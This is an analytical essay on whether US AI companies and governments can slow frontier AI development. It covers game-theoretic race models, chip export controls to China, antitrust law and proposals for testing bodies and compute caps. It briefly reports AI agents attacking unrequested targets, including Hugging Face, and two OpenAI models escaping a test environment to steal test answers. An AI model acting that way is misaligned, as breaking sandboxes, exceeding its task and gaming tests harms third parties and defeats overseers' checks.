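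The most detailed case that the United States can afford to slow down is Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Parrack thinks the few months' lead in research matters less than the American advantage in compute, which is about nine to one. "Pacing" here means running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they go on deploying AI. The argument has four steps:

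1. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.
2. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because experiments can't all run side by side. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a square-root rule.
3. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its own compute.
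4. It could spend the rest on safety and security, or keep more for research and extend its lead.

If American laboratories do research almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown during 2026, yet test scores suggest that it shrank. Copying could explain the difference. Parrack accepts that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal or distil American models, and notes that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. But Parrack argues that pacing would give them time to improve their security.

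Going fast can also cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. They suggest that a company would lose less by slowing down than it might seem, though it would still lose something.

None of this helps a single company much, because Parrack estimates an advantage for the United States as a whole, and Anthropic has no comparable margin over OpenAI or Google. The estimates support a slowdown that all the American companies join. If Anthropic slowed down alone, the companies to overtake it would most likely be American.

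### Whether it matters who gets there first

China is the clearest example of Amodei's third premise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he put the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he feared might use AI to seize power. China was second only to the United States in AI, had an autocratic government and already ran a high-tech surveillance state. Today a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei feared that automated weapons and surveillance would remove this limit. He also thought that whoever closed the loop first might gain a lead that nobody could overcome, which is why he thinks a few months could matter so much.

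Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He argues that a slightly better model would not obviously lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant.

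His last question is the hardest for Amodei. If AI systems started improving themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months could become permanent, but the systems would also be hardest to control, whoever owned them. The faster Amodei expects that self-improvement to be, the more dangerous it is both to come second and to come first without having taken enough care.

Other critics think Anthropic holds its view of China too firmly. In May 2026 the company published a paper with two scenarios for 2028 and said that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, compared this view to religious dogma and accused the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race serves the technology executives who tell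 it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after his inauguration that America "must win the AI war". A claim can be true even if executives profit from it, but their interest is a reason to want better evidence than a list of things an autocracy might do.

Amodei does not think Hassabis would build a surveillance state, so the premise needs a different defence when the rival is Google DeepMind. Amodei has offered a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a successful company with good safety practices pushes its competitors to adopt them. In November he described how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the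 practice.

He acknowledged the drawback, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leading company sets both the standard for safety and the speed that others try to match. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but that is hard to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic.

Two of Amodei's own remarks weaken the claim that his company cannot slow down. In a footnote he wrote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could drop a place and keep some of its influence. He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Since Anthropic survived those choices, it can evidently slow down somewhat, even if not by much.

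### Two games that fit the same remarks

The remaining premise is that nobody can enforce an agreement. How much this matters depends on what each side would do if it expected the other to slow down. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others choose, have two standard models for situations like this.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other slows down. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other side's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

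| Prisoner's dilemma | The other side slows | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If the other side slows down, racing is worth 4 points and slowing down is worth 3. If the other side races, racing is worth 2 and slowing down is worth 1. Racing is better by one point either way, so each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Both get 2 points, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

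An assurance game swaps the two highest values, so that slowing down together is the best outcome of all.

| Assurance game | The other side slows | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each side's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the other side slows down, slowing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is the better choice when *p* is more than one half. If the two sides trust each other, both will slow down and have no reason to cheat. Without that trust, both will race, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

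Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos fit both tables. They would like everyone to go slower, and in both games developers do better if they all slow down than if they all race. Amodei would not slow down while his rivals raced, and in both games a developer does worst by slowing down alone. The games differ only in what a developer would do if it was sure the others had slowed down, and Minton Beddoes didn't ask them about that.

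Chang came closer, but Hassabis's answer, "I think so", is consistent with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. It sounds more like the first, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a pause that everyone joins to a race, and is tempted to cheat only after the others have joined.

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help. An agreement works only if violations can be detected and the penalties outweigh what a side would gain by racing alone. In an assurance game, each side needs only enough evidence that the other will keep its word, so the difficulty of enforcement that Amodei raised would be a much smaller obstacle.

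The one-half threshold depends on the values assigned to each outcome, though. Amodei fears that if the democracies slowed down alone they might end up under a global dictatorship, and a value of 1 seems too high for that. If slowing alone is worth −7 and the other values stay the same, slowing is the better choice only when the chance that the other side also slows is above 90%. Someone with Amodei's fears could be in an assurance game with China and still have good reason to race.

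Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 100, sharing the result of a joint slowdown is worth 80, and a disaster is worth 0. If the joint slowdown carries a 5% risk of disaster, it is worth 76 on average. Racing alone is worth more than that only if its risk of disaster is below 24%. A government that puts this risk at 10% is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would be in an assurance game if it put the risk at 30%. The two sides may also disagree about the risk enough to be in different games.

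Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They think a race could end in war, loss of control over the AI, or the decay of democracy at home, so a state that understood this would rather cooperate than win. The argument depends on governments believing in those dangers. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of military and economic strength would still want to race.

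Amodei's position doesn't fit either table neatly. He wants the democracies to slow down somewhat while a lack of chips slows China more. This requires no promise from China, but it may make one harder to get. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that he ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. China's reaction to his September essay, in which he again asked Washington to withhold chips, gives this complaint some support. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported a hostile response from the Chinese commerce ministry.

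China may also value a joint slowdown less than the United States does, because China is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap between them would stay the same. That might be the best result in the table for the United States, but China might prefer to keep racing for a chance to win.

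Both models assume that developers choose only once. Real developers choose again with every new AI system, so each can slow down a little, watch what the others do and respond. Repetition often makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who cheat face retaliation in later rounds. It helps less if one side might win outright, since nobody could retaliate afterwards.

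### How many racers, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety AI developers will give up to stay ahead in a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so taking more care makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI turns out safe, so a level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster.

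A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them, *e*. A team doesn't mind who wins safely when enmity is 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster when it is 1.

The three authors worked out the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Here *n* is the number of teams, and safety can't go above 1:

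- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if the teams know nothing. With five teams it rises to 80%, because each has less chance of winning and so less reason to hold back. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When enmity is low, though, an extra team can reduce the risk slightly, because the ablest of three teams is likely to be better than the ablest of two.

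More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to an average of 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands has some reason to be careful, because it may cut its safety for nothing. If it knows a rival is just behind, it knows that being careful could lose it the race. When μ is 4, so that skill counts for much more, two teams that know nothing choose complete safety, but two teams that know everything still run a 23% risk because they are sometimes close together.

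Enmity makes as much difference as either of these. Reducing it from 1 to 0.25 lowers the risk from 67% to 23% for two teams with full information and a μ of 1. Amodei's remarks suggest high enmity towards the Chinese government and low enmity towards Hassabis, so the model supports his view that his race with Hassabis is the easier one to manage. The model also suggests that his warnings about China could make the race more dangerous by persuading Americans that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe.

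In this model, the dozens of Chinese developers Gul mentions matter less than one might expect from their number. When every team knows how far along the others are, the leader needs to worry only about the team in second place. Ten more companies six months behind do not add to the pressure unless one of them might catch up.

The model leaves out copying, which would let a careful leader slow down its followers too, and any way for the teams to make an agreement. Its warning about information concerns how capable a rival is, so it doesn't show that inspections are harmful. An inspector's confirmation that a rival has kept a promise to slow down is a different kind of information, and in an assurance game it allows both sides to stop racing.

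### What makes cooperation easier

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked at the problem from the other side in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), asking what would make companies more willing to cooperate on safety. They identified five conditions, and each of them changes something in the payoff tables:

| Condition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| High trust | Raises the chance that the other side slows |
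| Shared upside | Raises the value of slowing together |
| Low exposure | Makes slowing alone less costly |
| Low advantage | Lowers the value of racing alone |
| Shared downside | Lowers the value of racing together |

Parrack's argument about compute is mainly that a country with nine times its rival's compute loses less than one with a smaller lead if it slows down and the rival doesn't. Better security also reduces the loss, because it prevents the rival from using the slowdown to steal what the leader already has.

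An accident at one AI company can bring regulation or public anger on all of them, so each has a reason to care how fast the others are going. This shared risk became easier to see in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it.

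Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) models the competition to develop AGI and sets out conditions under which cooperation sustains itself. In the model, shared investment in safety becomes more valuable as more developers take part. The first few companies to join would benefit least, so they would need some other reason to start.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are better placed to cooperate than the United States and China are. Their leaders know each other and work together on safety, and Amodei says in the World Economic Forum transcript that both organisations are led by researchers and focus on hard scientific problems. But other American companies are also in the race, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can break competition law. In September Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be legally challenging and need government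 support.

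## Amodei's proposal to keep advanced chips from China

Amodei's way out of the race was for the United States to stop selling China advanced AI chips. In the World Economic Forum transcript he calls this one of the biggest things the country could do to "have the time to handle this". He gave the reasoning only in outline, but it has four steps:

1. With less compute, Chinese developers make slower progress.
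2. The American lead grows.
3. American developers can then slow down without being overtaken.
4. The only race left is "between me and Demis", and the two of them agree on a pace.

Minton Beddoes asked Amodei about the Trump administration's reason for selling, which she understood as binding China into American supply chains. If Chinese developers build their systems on chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker, Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei loses customers, and Washington could later cut off the developers' supply. Amodei replied that this might make sense for something like telecoms equipment, but that with AI it was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing profited, then boasting that the casings were American. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) opened with the comparison.

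Amodei said he meant the analogy to make clear how he saw the trade-off. It shows how dangerous he thinks AI is, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks AI is more like telecoms. It also misses the administration's point about dependence, because a company training AI models needs new chips every few years, while a country that has bought a bomb doesn't need to buy another.

### American policy in 2026

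The dispute was over Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's most advanced. The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, and until January 2026 it also refused nearly all applications to sell chips of the H200's class there. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, began to judge applications case by case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

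The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act in the week of the Davos meeting, Transformer reported. The bill, by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, would give Congress oversight of chip exports. Mast had just argued publicly about it with David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, while a dozen right-wing influencers posted suspiciously similar attacks on the bill.

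By 11 May the agency had licensed the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Pentagon links some of the buyers to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the agency, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

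Hardly any of these chips arrived. The agency's tables list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was part of the reason. Nvidia's suppliers had stopped making H200 components in January while they waited to see whether China would let the chips in, and in August it admitted only a limited number. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each Chinese company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips by then dominated the domestic market.

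China declined to become dependent, which weakens the administration's argument. The episode is also awkward for Amodei's argument, because China went almost without H200s in the first half of 2026, the same months in which analysts saw Chinese models closing in on American ones. Blocking this one product did not visibly lengthen the American lead, though this isn't a fair test of a real chip blockade, since Chinese companies had other sources of compute.

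By late November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still held licences. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that senators were still considering bills to let Congress review chip licences. Washington was thus closer to what Amodei wanted than it had been in January, but its rules still allowed the sales he objected to.

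### How tightly compute limits progress

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of Amodei's co-founders, published figures that seem to weaken the first step of the argument. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how AI companies might measure progress in order to limit it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute.

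Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes few chips. The American government approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba alone, and by a rough calculation, a cluster of that many H200s would reach that total in about 39 days. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice.

Kaplan also gave examples of models becoming more capable with almost no change in the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly equal at prediction, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Algorithms are harder to stop at a border than chips because they can spread through published papers and engineers who change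 jobs.

The day after Kaplan's post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the figures "really bad news" for plans to slow the spread of AI by controlling compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's claim covered only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more.

Chips still matter a great deal to research, even if the final training run is small, because researchers find better algorithms by trying out ideas, and each trial uses compute. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. It would be unlikely to spend that much if compute no longer mattered. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, discussed the same figures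 in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, and called compute an important foundation of AI research. He also warned that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms.

Some algorithms are also of little use to a developer with few chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A Chinese company that copied such a method but had only enough chips for small runs would gain little.

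Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that makes it possible to estimate what a chip shortage would do:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose that Chinese developers would otherwise move as fast as American ones, and that export controls take away part of their research compute but none of their researchers. The formula then gives these results:

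| Compute they keep | Research pace | Ground lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 3 months |
| 25% | 54% | 6 months |
| 13% | 40% | 7 months |
| 3% | 21% | 9 months |

Halving China's compute would therefore add about three months a year to the American lead. That would be useful, but far too little to reach "Demis's timeline". To turn two years into five, American companies would have to work at 40% of their normal pace. For them to do so and keep their lead the same length, China would have to lose 87% of its research compute. Turning one year into five would require it to lose about 97%.

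The formula is simple, and it favours China by assuming that a developer with fewer chips keeps all its research labour. AI systems now do some of that labour, and they run on chips. If they did all of it, a developer that lost half its compute would also lose half its labour, and would work at half speed instead of 73%. A 60% cut would then be enough to stretch two years into five. Chips should therefore matter most if Amodei is right that AI will soon do most of the work of building AI. Kaplan's figures show that China doesn't need many chips to train one good model, but they don't show how quickly it could keep finding better methods with few chips.

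### Chips from elsewhere, and copying

Washington would have to do much more than refuse to sell H200s to cut China's compute by anything like 60%. Chinese chips are the most lasting difficulty, because each sale Nvidia loses could go to Huawei, and Amodei himself expected a blockade to work for only a few years. Smuggling is another difficulty, and the American government is investigating whether Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

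Chinese companies could also legally rent time in other countries on chips they were not allowed to buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Megaspeed offered this service from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department restricted the practice on 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries must now identify the final user, and sellers need extra licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) described the rule as closing a loophole, but a customer willing to smuggle chips may also be willing to lie about who is renting them.

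Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way around the controls. It takes some chips, but it saves many of the experiments that the original developer had to run. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. Reuters reported in November that, according to one unnamed American official, the American government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

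Export controls don't stop distillation and may encourage it, since a company short of chips has more reason to copy. Whether this ruins Amodei's plan depends on what he wants the lead for. Distillation is a serious problem if American companies need China to be years behind. It matters less if they only need to stay ahead, because a company that relies on copying would find it hard to pass the company it copies. To get ahead, China would have to do its own research, which a shortage of chips would slow.

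### What a longer lead would be used for

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had said that democracies could use a lead to build AI more carefully. In September, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But slowing down would shrink that lead unless China's progress slowed as much. The November essay had the same tension, since Amodei wanted both to slow down and to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

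American companies could instead use a longer lead to keep racing each other. They were ahead of China throughout 2026, and by Amodei's account progress became drastically faster from about the summer. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to another source of pressure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and beating OpenAI commercially. A company in that position has reason to hurry even if a chip ban eliminates Chinese competition.

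Amodei's proposal could make regulation easier, though. American companies and officials regularly cite China when they resist regulation, and they would find it harder to do so if China were several years behind. Parliaments and regulators could then impose a slower pace than the companies would choose. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei grouped export controls with measures that "preserve optionality" and added that such measures were not enough. That seems right, since somebody would still have to decide to slow down, even if a longer lead made it safer.

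### More companies than two

Amodei was probably right that he and Hassabis could agree. But he described a contest between their two companies and left out at least three others that are building frontier models. OpenAI, Meta or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could take the lead if Anthropic and Google DeepMind slowed down together.

By September the idea had wider support. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft publicly agreed when Amodei called for pacing, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier, and Parekh's list does not include Meta. Agreeing was easy for the four leaders because Amodei had not yet asked them to accept a particular limit.

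Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe one form a definite limit could take. Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its compute, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable, to safety research and serving customers. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and should be used to set up something more lasting.

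The companies don't yet agree on what to limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan objected that developers might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which could create other safety problems. Anthropic would rather measure what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI it does. Amodei and Hassabis might be able to settle this between themselves, but agreement among five companies would be harder because they have different strengths and each would prefer the limit that hurts it least.

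### What competition law allows

They would also have to be careful how they settled it, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever their effects, but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. It isn't certain how they would classify a pact to develop AI more slowly. If it were illegal, executives could in principle go to prison, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

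Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that this argument should be made to Congress.

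Governments have also acted against companies for slowing a technology down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which made the public less safe, a pact on AI would be meant to protect people. But the cases show that competition law covers the pace of research as well as prices.

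Without an exemption, each company may still decide on its own to slow down and announce it, and the companies may lobby together for a law that binds them all. Pachocki's proposal fits this fairly well, because each company would adopt the limits individually. The legal risk grows if they first talk privately about what each will do, since a court can infer an agreement from such talks and the matching behaviour that follows. Amodei said he was "very confident" about working it out with Hassabis, but on this view their lawyers would tell them to avoid roughly that.

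The government could reduce or remove this legal risk in several ways:

- The Justice Department can issue a letter saying that it doesn't intend to sue over a proposed agreement. Customers and competitors could still sue.
- The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government did this for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.
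- Congress can pass a special exemption. A 1984 law already reduces the penalties for companies that do research jointly, but it was not written for companies that agree to do less research.
- Congress can impose the same limit on every company, which makes an agreement between them unnecessary.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. A law is the cleanest solution because it would bind companies that would never have signed a pact. It also partly answers Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself. But if all companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and Karpf thought the leader was Anthropic. A competition authority would have good reason to be suspicious if the market leader wrote the terms. An American exemption also would not protect the companies from European law.

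### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement with China

Even if American companies could reach an agreement among themselves, Amodei's plan assumes that China will keep developing AI as fast as its chips allow. The security dilemma suggests that the controls also make a real agreement with China less likely, because Beijing will see them as hostile and doubt any invitation to slow down together. China's preference for its own chip makers, even when Washington was willing to let it buy the H200, fits this view.

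However, the two governments kept talking in 2026 while the controls were in force. In September, during a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to see President Xi Jinping for the third time that year. None of this amounts to an agreement to slow AI development.

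Supporters of controls can also argue that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, which it would lack if it expected to win. If China were short of chips and falling behind, it would gain from a deal that stopped the United States from pulling further ahead. The United States could also offer to sell China more chips in return for limits on their use.

In his November essay, Amodei calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He doesn't propose lifting the controls in return for cooperation. If China will face them whether or not it cooperates, they give it no reason to cooperate. But if Washington lifts them as part of a deal, China gets the chips it would need to break the deal and race ahead. American negotiators might reduce that risk by releasing chips gradually, as long as they could check how China was using them. They would have to do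 it fairly soon, because access to American chips will be worth less to China every year that its own chips improve.

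## Hassabis's proposal for international standards, and what an enforceable agreement needs

Amodei relied on a chip ban because he thought an enforceable agreement with China was very hard to reach. Hassabis wanted countries to come to an understanding anyway. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he argued that AI would cross borders and affect all of humanity, and the only specific measure he named was "minimum safety standards for deployment". He thought Amodei would agree on that.

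A deployment standard sets conditions that a model must meet before its developer releases it. The developer might have to show that the model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. This limits which models reach the public, but not how fast a company trains them or how it uses them internally. Hassabis raised the slower pace separately, after the standards, and hedged it much more heavily. Even if every country adopted the standards, developers could still reach AGI on Amodei's timeline.

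Such standards would miss cases like the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they stole the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, but the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check before release would not have covered it.

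### An AI version of CERN

Hassabis's more ambitious idea was a joint laboratory similar to CERN, which twelve European states founded in the 1950s to build physics machines that none of them could easily afford alone. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work, and the lab publishes its results. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a set of notes on an earlier interview, records Hassabis's view that such a project was the best path for the "final few years of the AGI project". Countries would work out together which designs were safe, and afterwards each could have its own AGI.

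If the members of a joint laboratory closed their own frontier projects or merged them into it, its scientists could stop to study a worrying model without falling behind a rival. Otherwise the laboratory would be one more competitor. CERN's founders did not have to ask companies to give up a business worth billions, and CERN's policy of open publication would be a bad rule for a laboratory whose results could help outsiders build AGI carelessly.

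Minton Beddoes dismissed the idea at Davos as "a million years" from the real world. Amodei responded by talking about chips, and nobody on stage defended the idea. By July, Hassabis was promoting a smaller institution that one government could set up on its own.

### The testing body Hassabis proposed in July

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for national-security risks. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should hold a majority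 on the board, and suggested winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

It would operate as follows:

1. The body sets benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and raises them as AI improves. Models below the line, including most from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. At first, developers volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
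3. The body tests for skill at cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. It revises the tests about every quarter and eventually keeps some of them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of deployment in the American market, whichever country a model comes from.

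This would hardly slow development. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and each spends 30 days in review. Customers get each model a month later but still get a new one every three months. During the review, the company can train the next model and use the finished one for its own research. Only a model that failed would face a longer delay. Thirty days is also not much longer than the two and a half weeks that Anthropic, according to Axios, had just spent negotiating the release of models the government had frozen overnight.

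Hassabis wrote that if the situation became serious enough, the body could take stronger measures, including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". At Davos he had said only that a slower pace would need coordination; now he named an institution that could provide it. But he did not say who would decide that the situation was serious enough, how much the companies would slow down, or what would happen to one that refused. The only sanction he described was exclusion from the American market, which matters little to a Chinese company that sells at home.

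Still, the body would be useful to anyone planning a slowdown. It would see every American frontier model and could measure how quickly they were improving. Federal supervision might also ease the competition-law problem.

### What has to be settled before an agreement is enforceable

An enforceable agreement must specify what it limits, how to measure it, how to detect violations and how to respond to them. Hassabis's plan covers these points for model releases, but a slowdown needs rules for development. The most detailed proposal for such rules is a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model.

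| | Hassabis's July plan | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Release of models that fail a test | Arithmetic operations used in training |
| How to measure it | Benchmarks and safety tests | Number of chips, their speed and running time |
| How to find cheats | Watch what is on sale | Track chips, inspect data centres, look for secret sites |
| What follows | No access to the American market | Whatever the parties have agreed |

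*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which name a cap. The lowest cap, 10²⁴ operations, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Another proposal sets the cap at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. By Kaplan's figures, a cap of 10²⁷ would have stopped few of Anthropic's 2026 models, but both proposals that set it would also require a licence from 10²⁵ upwards.

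An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching the cap of 10²⁵ operations, for example, would take one chip about 290,000 days, or 290,000 chips one day. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take, along with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on how conspicuous each would be.

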